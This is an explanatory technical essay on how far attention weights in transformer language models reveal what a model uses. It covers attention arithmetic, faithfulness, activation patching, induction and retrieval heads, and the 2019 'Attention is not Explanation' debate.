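# Attention weights and geometric alternatives as guides to what a language model uses

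## What attention computes and what a faithful reading would be

A language model is a program that estimates which word or word fragment is likely to come next in a text. Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Transformers use an operation called attention to move information between the words of a text. For each word, attention divides a total weight of 1 among the words that word can draw on. Many people read these attention weights as a record of which words the model used. Vaswani and colleagues encouraged that reading by suggesting that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printing examples in which parts of the network seemed to follow the structure of a sentence.

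Whether this trust in attention weights is justified depends on what the weights do inside the model and on what makes an explanation of a model correct.

### From text to vectors

A transformer works on tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or punctuation marks. Models differ in how they split text into tokens, and the splits often fall in odd places. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The 2017 transformer used 512 numbers per token, and large models can use tens of thousands.

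A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the existing vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as the central object of the design. At any position and depth, the residual stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it.

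In models that write text from left to right, a mask stops each position from drawing on later ones. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. To write a second token, the model runs again with the first one appended to its input.

Because positions exchange information at every layer, the vector at a position soon stops being about its own token. Lincroft and colleagues show this with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding at an intermediate layer. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer-20 vector at the token "Tower" was closest to "France", and "Paris" ranked third. An attention map at that layer would show a link to "Tower" even if the link carried information about Paris.

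### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer contains several heads (eight in the 2017 model), which run in parallel, each with its own matrices. Take a single head at position $i$, where the residual stream vector is $x_i$.

1. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i$. It multiplies the vector at every available position $j$ by another matrix, $W_K$, to get a key, $k_j$.
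2. It compares the query with each key by a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Vectors that point in similar directions give a large positive number. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the lists, gives the score.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, all positive and adding up to 1.
4. A third matrix, $W_V$, turns each $x_j$ into a value vector. The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds them up.
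5. An output matrix, $W_O$, converts the sum to the size of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

Step 2 divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ to keep them from growing with $d$. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. With $d = 64$, as in the 2017 model, typical scores would be around 8 in size, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training would then stall, because small changes to the scores would hardly change the weights. Dividing by 8 brings typical scores back to around 1.

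In symbols, the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

and the head adds to the residual stream

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O .$$

Vaswani and colleagues wrote the calculation up to step 4 for all positions at once, as $\text{softmax}(QK^{\mathsf T}/\sqrt{d})\,V$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematically equivalent version that is much easier to interpret. In this version, each earlier token contributes one term, which is an attention weight times a transformed value vector, $x_j W_V W_O$.

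An attention head has two parts. The query-key part ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) determines where information comes from, and the value-output part ($W_V$ and $W_O$) determines what information moves and in what form it arrives. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, record every attention weight, and run it again with those weights frozen. In the simplest case, a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward networks, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, and everything that can still vary passes through the value-output part.

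They also found that this split causes mistakes. A head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Its query-key part links "keep" to "in" and "at", and its value-output part separately links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", so the head can't match each ending to the right preposition.

An attention matrix records only the result of the query-key part. A small example shows how much this can leave out. Suppose a head compares the current position with three tokens and gets scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the tokens' transformed value vectors have lengths 0.1, 2 and 3. Softmax raises $e \approx 2.718$ to each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 11.11.

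| Token | Score | Attention weight | Length of transformed value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.27 |

Token A gets two thirds of the attention but contributes least. Token C would hardly show up on a heat map, yet it contributes about four times as much as A. The numbers are invented, but the formula allows such cases. How often real heads behave this way is an empirical question, and researchers have measured the gap between attention and contribution.

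The lengths of individual contributions also don't show how the contributions combine. If those of B and C point in opposite directions, they largely cancel, leaving a vector of length 0.22. Ultimately, the effect on the output is what matters. To estimate it, Ferrando and colleagues multiply a contribution by the unembedding's column for a candidate word, which gives the amount the contribution adds directly to that word's logit. This method, which they call direct logit attribution, leaves out whatever later layers do with the contribution.

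### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that plausibility and faithfulness should be kept separate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on a false account of where the prediction came from and will probably never find out, which Jacovi and Goldberg think may be the worst case.

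People can't check faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need one. Measuring whether explanations help people do their jobs doesn't show whether they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so they would trust the model at the right moments and perform better, even though every highlight was arbitrary.

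The attention maps that Vaswani and colleagues printed in 2017 are mostly evidence of plausibility. When a head links grammatically related words, we learn something about the head, because the weights are part of the computation, but little about how much the output depends on the link. Jacovi and Goldberg use attention as their example of a mechanism that people considered interpretable by design until experiments cast doubt on it. They want claims that a mechanism is interpretable by design to be tested in the same way as any other explanation.

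Which tests, though? The field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests lean on one or more of these assumptions, which they set out without endorsing:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

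The assumption about two models is false if taken literally, because two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same list. The independence assumption fails whenever one word changes the meaning of another, as "not" does. A test built on either assumption can still be useful, but a faithful explanation may fail it because the assumption is wrong. This is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg would stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Any explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs, and whether that is good enough for the purpose.

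### Testing by intervention

Reading an attention matrix is a form of observation. Lincroft and colleagues contrast observation, which can show what information a model holds, with intervention, which can show what it uses. Researchers intervene by changing the input text, a component such as a head, or a single internal value, and checking whether the output changes.

The oldest and simplest intervention is to remove a token and measure its importance by how much the probability of the model's original answer changes. An attention map passes this test if it gives high weights to the tokens whose removal lowers that probability most. But testing tokens one at a time assumes that their effects are independent, which isn't always true. If a film review says "dreadful" in one sentence and "awful" in the next, the model may still call the review negative when either word is deleted. Both words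 then score near zero, although deleting both might flip the verdict. Some researchers therefore delete all the top-ranked tokens together, which should change the prediction if the explanation is right, or keep only those tokens, which should preserve it. In all of these tests, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, a text with tokens removed may be unlike anything the model met in training, and its output may change for that reason alone.

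Removing a head tests part of the model instead of part of the text. Experimenters can replace the head's output with zeros, with its average over many texts, or with its output on an unrelated text. Zeros are the crudest choice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning inside a model and that the average is slightly more principled.

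The main problem with measuring a component's contribution by removing it is that the rest of the model partly compensates. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies individual heads on ordinary training text. In its example, a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct next token, but removing the head may lower that logit by only 0.2 because changes later in the model make up the other 0.3. Measuring only the drop would miss more than half of the head's direct contribution.

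Rushing and Nanda's results don't support correcting for this with a fixed multiplier. The amount of repair varied widely between heads and, for the same head, from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Part of the repair, possibly 30%, didn't require another component to compensate. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left gets bigger.

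Removing a head is also a blunt way to judge its attention map, because it removes the query-key and value-output parts together. If performance collapses, the head mattered, but we still don't know whether its attention weights were a good guide to why.

Activation patching is more precise. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one value, such as the output of one head at one position, with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that value carried information about the landmark. The prompt that supplies the saved value determines what the experiment can detect. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model represents the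 language.

The same feature also limits patching, which can only find components that respond to the difference between the prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", any part of the model that registers that the answer is a country behaves identically in both runs, so patching could miss it even if it is essential.

The direction of copying matters too. Copying a value from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether the value is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a component fires only if two earlier components, A and B, are both working. Breaking either one stops it, so an experimenter testing for necessity would detect both, but restoring only one has no effect, so an experimenter testing for sufficiency would miss them. If A or B is enough by itself,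 as with a head that has a backup, restoring either one works but breaking only one does no harm. An experimenter who tested only for necessity would then wrongly conclude that both were irrelevant.

### Vectors, distances, subspaces and manifolds

Patching has a further weakness that is easiest to explain with geometry, and the alternatives to attention weights rely on the same vocabulary.

A vector can be treated as a list of numbers or as an arrow. For example, "3 km east, 4 km north" is a list of two numbers and also an arrow from the starting point, 5 km long by Pythagoras's theorem. The distance between two vectors is the distance between the tips of their arrows when both start at the same point. Length and distance work the same way for lists of 512 numbers or more, though nobody can picture arrows in that many dimensions.

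A subspace is a line, a plane, or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the starting point, called the origin. If one corner of a room is the origin, the floor is part of a two-dimensional subspace. When a lamp is directly above an object, the object's shadow on the floor shows the part of its position that lies in that subspace. According to Elhage and colleagues, an attention head often uses a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions in a residual stream that may have thousands, so two heads can write to the same stream with almost no interference. Experimenters can also patch a single subspace, replacing the part of a vector that lies in it and leaving the rest unchanged.

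A manifold is a smooth shape that may curve, such as a circle or the surface of the Earth. Up close it looks flat, but the distance between two points along it can be longer than the straight line between them. London and Sydney, for example, are further apart by air than they would be through a straight tunnel. The transformer architecture itself creates a curved shape, because its standard normalising step places every vector on a sphere before the learned rescaling.

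Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how patching can create vectors that a network never produces naturally. Suppose the network's natural vectors for some category fill a disc of radius $r$, with one vector at the eastern edge and another at the northern edge. Patching the east-west coordinate of the first together with the north-south coordinate of the second gives a vector $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge, even though each coordinate is within its normal range. The paper proves that enough patching of this sort produces vectors outside the natural region for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

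They then measured three popular intervention methods on real models and found that all three shifted the internal vectors away from their natural distribution. This shift can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, and the experiment may then appear to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in the model's normal operation. Whether the shift is harmless depends on the claim being tested, so a patching result is weaker evidence when nobody has checked how far the patched vectors are from the natural distribution.

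A good reason to think about the residual stream geometrically is that its individual coordinates have no particular meaning. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the entire stream, adjust every matrix that touches it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The rotation would change the coordinates but preserve lengths, distances and angles. However, two vectors can lie close together without any later layer using that fact, so a geometric reading has to pass the same intervention tests as an attention map.

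Researchers disagree about what to read in a language model to learn what it uses. Some hold that attention weights are informative, since they are part of the computation and often match recognisable relations between words. Others hold that the weights mislead, because a large weight may have little effect and quite different weights may produce the same answer. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) found that the debate about attention weights alone was spread over several research areas that seldom cited one another. Elhage and colleagues treat attention as readable once each head is analysed for what it moves as well as where it moves it from. Researchers who take a geometric view prefer to read the vectors themselves, through their distances, their subspaces and the shapes they form. Others would rebuild the model around a structure meant to be readable.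 One such proposal drops attention and describes pairs of tokens as planes, each identified by a list of numbers called Plücker coordinates.

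## The case that attention weights show what a model uses

The first argument for reading attention weights is that they are part of the computation. Many ways of explaining a model estimate afterwards how much each word mattered, whereas an attention weight is the number by which a head multiplies a token's value vector. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) calls attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning, which is "how much a particular word will be weighted when computing the next representation" of the current word. In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether that meaning amounts to an explanation, when *Attention is not Explanation* drew the reply *Attention is not not Explanation*.

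Attention is also the only part of a standard transformer that moves information between positions. Every other part works on one position at a time. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, and therefore no attention. It predicts from the current token alone, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". If a prediction depends on an earlier word, some head must have given weight to that word's position, or to a later position that had already received the information. A head that gives a position a weight near zero takes almost nothing from it, unless the value vector there is unusually long.

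Attention weights show how strongly a head connects each pair of tokens. To infer from them what the model uses, we also need to know what that head's connections are for, and researchers have worked this out for some heads.

### Heads that follow grammar

BERT is an older language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. The version that Clark and colleagues studied has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. They tested whether each head, without further training, picked out grammatical links between words. For each word in a set of annotated *Wall Street Journal* sentences, they found the other word that received the most attention and checked whether the annotation linked the two. Because related words often stand close together, they compared each head with the best fixed-distance rule, such as "always pick the word two places to the left".

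| Grammatical relation | Best head | Best fixed-position rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the", "cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Verb and subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The large gaps in the top rows are impressive because BERT was never trained on grammatical labels. Another head did fairly well at coreference, the task of matching expressions that refer to the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that looks for the same main word and 69% for a more elaborate set of rules.

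The bottom rows are much weaker, and Clark and colleagues don't credit individual heads with capturing grammatical structure as a whole. They did better with a learned combination of heads. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, describes similarly mixed results. Two studies with different data and methods both found heads that pick out the objects of verbs, but in another case BERT's weights were close to uniform where one might have expected strong links between related words.

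High accuracy on this test shows that a head's weights match a relation grammarians recognise, but not that BERT's predictions would suffer without the head. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing that. It studied translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. Some heads nearly always pointed to an adjacent word. Others followed grammatical relations, such as verb to object, where accuracy in one English–Russian model was 78%, against 41% for the best guess based on position. One head in the first layer tended to point to the rarest words in the sentence.

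Voita and colleagues tested which heads the models needed by multiplying each head's output by an adjustable gate and continuing training with a penalty for open gates. They froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it couldn't compensate for the missing heads. Removing 38 of the 48 heads cost the English–Russian model only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations on which the full model scored about 30. The specialised heads were removed last. When 17 heads remained in a model trained on subtitles, they still covered every function the researchers had identified.

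The pruning result is better evidence for the functions than for any particular attention map. The encoder kept training during the pruning, and when few heads were left, some that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar too. Closing a gate also removes the information a head copies as well as its attention pattern, so the pruning doesn't test the pattern alone.

Voita and colleagues compared attention weights with importance more directly. They estimated each head's importance by tracing the model's output score back through the network, and measured how sharply the head focused by averaging its largest attention weight. The two measures agreed reasonably well. The one clear exception was the rare-word head. It was the most important head in its layer, but its largest weights were low on average, so someone looking for strong lines on a heatmap would have missed it.

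### Induction heads

With induction heads, researchers can follow the calculation from start to finish. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head makes "B" more likely. Suppose a story introduces Marie Tobler and mentions "Marie" again a page later. Assuming that each name is one token, the head raises the logit of "Tobler". Elhage and colleagues, who discovered these heads in small models, found that the calculation takes two heads in successive layers:

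1. At the position of "Tobler", a first-layer head gives most of its attention to the previous token, "Marie", and copies information about it. The residual stream at "Tobler" now holds both the current token and the one before it.
2. When "Marie" appears again, a second-layer head, the induction head, turns that token into a query.
3. The induction head builds its keys from the part of the residual stream that records the *previous* token. The key at "Tobler" therefore represents "Marie".
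4. The query and the key match, so the induction head gives a large attention weight to "Tobler".
5. Its value-output part copies the token found there, which raises the logit of "Tobler".

The trick is in the keys. Suppose that the first-layer head puts all its weight on the preceding token. Then the induction head's score for position $j$, seen from the current position $n$, contains the term

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\bigl(x_n W_Q^{(2)}\bigr)\cdot\bigl(x_{j-1} W_V^{(1)} W_O^{(1)} W_K^{(2)}\bigr),$$

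where $x$ stands for the original token vectors and the superscripts mark the layer. Training has shaped these matrices so that the term is large when the tokens at $n$ and $j-1$ are the same. A one-layer model can't do this, because its keys carry no record of the preceding token. The copying heads that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models were cruder. They copied earlier tokens to places where general statistics made those tokens plausible.

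Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so knowing which words usually follow which did not help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the previous repetition. The matrices also fit the account. By an admittedly imperfect summary measure, the query-key parts of these heads favoured matching tokens and their value-output parts favoured copying. The researchers later corrected a software error that had hidden some of the interactions between heads. After the correction, the previous-token head kept its role, but two of the induction heads also depended on a head that attends to several recent tokens.

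These findings come from two-layer models without feed-forward networks. Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many induction heads that work on the same principle. A follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022), examines how much these heads contribute to a model's ability to pick up patterns from its input. The heads may also have other functions on ordinary text.

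An induction head's map links the second "Marie" to "Tobler", and in many cases that link is a good explanation of the prediction. The first-layer head's map shows only that each word attends to its neighbour, which looks trivial unless we know that the induction head builds its keys from what the first-layer head copied. Even the induction head's map is incomplete, since the first "Marie" determined where the head would attend but needn't receive any weight from it.

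### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy facts out of long texts. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. One needle described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. A head got credit for a token in the needle if its largest attention weight was on that token when the model wrote the same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens it got credit for.

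Across about 600 such tests per model, in four model families, only 3% to 6% of heads averaged a score above 0.1. Wu and colleagues called these retrieval heads. Models adapted from the same base model had very similar retrieval heads, with score correlations above 0.8.

They then masked the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, and every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Masking random heads did much less damage. With only a few of the strongest heads masked, a model might recall the sandwich but not the park. With more masked, it made up a fluent but false answer. In one model, masking also cut scores on questions about recent news articles, by a reported 9.2% and 23.1%, but had little effect when the model answered general knowledge questions directly from memory. The weights were also informative without masking, because when an intact model invented an answer, its retrieval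 heads were mostly attending to the first token instead of the needle.

Later work has confirmed that such heads exist. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares four open models in which one key position-encoding setting varies by up to a hundredfold, and concludes that this setting doesn't stop retrieval heads from forming. But other work challenges the idea that these heads form a small, fixed set. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same criterion separately to each generated token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads met it at an average step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at some point. Masking the heads that were active at each step hurt retrieval far more than masking a similar number from a fixed list. Accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0 as the number of active heads masked per step rose to 20, even though other retrieval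 heads became active to compensate.

I think this is about the best evidence for attention weights. Lin and colleagues chose the heads using only the weights and the generated token, and those turned out to be the heads the model needed. But they studied verbatim copying, where the token that a head attends to is itself the answer.

Most questions about a document require more than copying text from it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) warns that a copying test may miss heads that retrieve by meaning, and that the heads it does find generalise poorly to other domains. Heads can instead be scored by how much attention they direct from the question to the relevant context. *DySCO* (2026) uses this method because it generalises well.

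Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, argue that attention alone isn't enough to identify the heads that retrieve information when the answer must be inferred. In their illustration, a model has to infer the answer "Yuki" from a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Another gives it a weight of only 0.08 but raises that logit by 1.3. They therefore score each head by how much it adds to the answer's logit from the relevant passage, compared with the rest of the text.

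Their intervention is unusually well suited to studying attention weights because it replaces each chosen head's query with an average query, which changes where the head attends but leaves its value-output part alone. When they disturbed 50 heads chosen by their own scoring method in Qwen3-8B, an open model, its answer score fell from 0.401 to 0. It fell only to 0.292 when they disturbed 50 heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' method. The model's factual recall and arithmetic stayed near normal when its top-scoring heads were disturbed, so the damage was specific to retrieval.

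Gema and colleagues also tried a version of their method for scoring heads that used only attention weights but still compared the passage with the rest of the text. The heads selected this way brought the score down to 0.148. Across six models, this version was weaker than the full method on three, about equal on two and stronger on one. Attention weights compared in this way are therefore a fair guide to which heads retrieve, but less dependable than weights combined with the heads' outputs.

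Better retrieval doesn't have to come from different attention maps, either. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) finds that, among models of equal size, those with fewer, wider heads retrieve better even though they have about the same number of retrieval heads. The improvement came with larger retrieval heads and changes to token embeddings and feed-forward networks, which attention maps don't show.

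### Agreement across 67 models

If attention weights reflected only the accidents of training, one would expect unrelated models to distribute attention differently. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, tested this on 67 open models, from 0.27 billion to 117 billion parameters, and 850 documents. Their measure, marginal attention, ranks the tokens of a document by how much attention they receive overall. For token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens it is proportional to

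$$m_j = \sum_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \ge j} a_{ij}^{(h)}\,\bigl\lVert x_j^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}\bigr\rVert ,$$

which averages each head's attention weight over all positions, multiplies it by the length of the transformed value vector, and adds up the heads. Raw weights without the lengths gave similar agreement between models.

After removing the effect of position in the text, Maiorca and colleagues found that a model's ranking correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, and at 0.02 with the consensus on a different document. The agreement rose slightly without punctuation, so punctuation didn't explain it.

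This regularity isn't yet evidence of use, because sixty-seven models could all give heavy attention to the same tokens without depending on them to the same degree. To connect attention with use, Maiorca and colleagues used the Jacobian, which measures how much a tiny change to each input token's vector would change the output logits. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this measure of influence correlated at 0.635 with marginal attention and at 0.534 with raw attention weights. That is some support, though it comes from one small model and concerns very small changes. They also found that the patterns of influence in two models without attention, Mamba and RWKV-4, matched the transformers' marginal attention about as well as a transformer's own influence did. The shared ranking may therefore be due more to the text than to attention. Because the ranking averages over all positions, it also doesn't show which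 token led to a particular word in the output.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that stable patterns of attention don't always indicate what a model will need later. While processing a long text, a model stores key and value vectors for every token, and deleting some of them saves memory. Maiorca and colleagues gave each head a fixed storage allowance based on its share of the model's attention, which hardly varies between documents. Allowances based on attention during ordinary reading did worse than an existing method with no fixed allowances. When they instead measured attention while the model repeated a text back, which was also stable, the allowances worked well. On Qwen3-8B, with storage cut to an eighth, the model scored 91.8 on a long-text benchmark with these allowances, against 72.8 for the existing method and 95.4 with nothing deleted.

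### Readable heads and arbitrary heatmaps

The best evidence, from induction and retrieval heads, supports the claim that some heads have attention weights with a clear meaning, but not the broader claim that a heatmap from an arbitrary head or layer explains an output. Researchers knew what to look for in the maps of induction and retrieval heads because they had already specified a function, checked it on many inputs, and examined the head's matrices or disabled the head.

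A reader with an arbitrary heatmap has none of this information, and much of the attention it shows may serve no function. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 went to a marker that separates stretches of text. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, most words other than nouns attended to this marker, apparently because the head's function didn't apply to them. They ignored such markers when scoring heads on grammar. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds a related problem in a simplified theoretical model. Softmax weights have to add up to 1, so a head that isn't focused on the relevant token must put its weight on irrelevant ones, which makes the maps noisy.

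Averaging the heads into a single map doesn't solve this because, as Voita and colleagues point out, it hides the roles of individual heads and ignores differences in their importance. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) propose using attention maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with interventions.

Elhage and colleagues explain that in their attention-only models, a head that acts in isolation is straightforward to interpret, because its attention weights show where the information came from and its value-output part shows the effect on the logits. But when heads build on one another's output, as the two heads behind induction do, an attention map read by itself can give the wrong idea of what a head is for.

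## The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Unlike the maps of induction and retrieval heads, many attention maps published by 2019 came without any study of what the attention was doing. To make them, researchers trained a classifier, shaded each input word by its attention weight, and presented the darkest words as the reason for the prediction.

Most of these classifiers were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and update a running summary. The usual kind was a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the text in both directions, so its vector for each word also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer then gives each word one weight, adds up the weighted vectors and passes the sum to an output layer. Each input therefore has one attention map, whereas a transformer would have hundreds.

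### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention maps on film reviews, news articles, tweets, hospital discharge notes, question answering, and natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

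They compared attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient of a word is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that word's input. Leave-one-out importance is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They also repeated the gradient test on a simpler model that processes each word separately, so that no word's vector contains information about neighbouring words. Ranges in the table cover the different labels in a dataset.

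| Dataset | LSTM: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Words processed separately: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 0.31–0.33 | 0.16–0.36 | 0.57–0.59 |
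| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

The last column suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the LSTM. Without it, each vector holds one word, so a weight on the vector is a weight on the word, and attention agrees fairly well with the gradient. The LSTM blends information from across the sentence into each vector, so attention weights apply to those blends, while the other two measures are still computed for individual words.

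Jain and Wallace's critics mostly accepted this part. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, called it convincing and criticized other parts of the paper. A later objection is that explanation methods often disagree with one another, especially on transformers, as *Order in the Court* (2021) reports, so a low correlation between two rankings doesn't show which of them is wrong. Jain and Wallace had already said that neither of their measures was the ground truth. But in the LSTMs, those two measures agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

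### Removing the most attended items

Working independently, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They asked only whether the weights correctly rank by importance the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain, and not whether the weights explain a prediction in terms of words. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes, such as the topic of a question or the star rating of a review. Some models attended to words and then to sentences, and others attended to all the words at once.

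To test a vector, they set its weight to zero, scaled up the other weights so they again added to 1, and reran the output layer. Without the scaling, the weighted sum of the vectors would have shrunk to a size that never occurred in training.

Removing the most attended item usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect what the model uses. But the difference was often tiny, even when the top item's weight was 0.4 higher than the random item's. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, removing the top sentence changed the decision when removing a random one didn't in about 8% to 12% of documents. In 84% to 90%, neither removal changed the decision, even though most documents had only a few sentences.

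They then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with a ranking by gradient, meaning how strongly the model's confidence in its decision responds to each attention weight. Attention often needed fewer removals than the random order. The gradient needed fewer than attention on more than half of the documents in 10 of the 16 models that had an encoder, the part that blends context into each vector. In all 16, the gradient needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as attention did. In some models, the decision didn't change until nearly every item was gone.

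Serrano and Smith point out that late changes alone don't prove much against attention, because a text may repeat its evidence. Repetition doesn't explain the difference between attention and gradients, though, since both rankings were tested on the same documents.

The encoder again made a large difference. Decisions changed sooner when each vector could draw on only two neighbours on either side, and sooner still with no encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe guide to it.

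### Whether an explanation must be the only one

Jain and Wallace's best-known experiment changed the weights and left everything else alone. First they shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Then they searched for the most different set of weights that would leave the prediction almost where it was. In symbols, they looked for weights $a'$ that

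$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(a', a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\sum_{k}\lvert \hat y'_k-\hat y_k\rvert \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the probability the model gives to answer $k$. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 for identical ones to about 0.69 for ones with no overlap. For classification they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01, so with two classes the predicted probability could move by no more than one percentage point.

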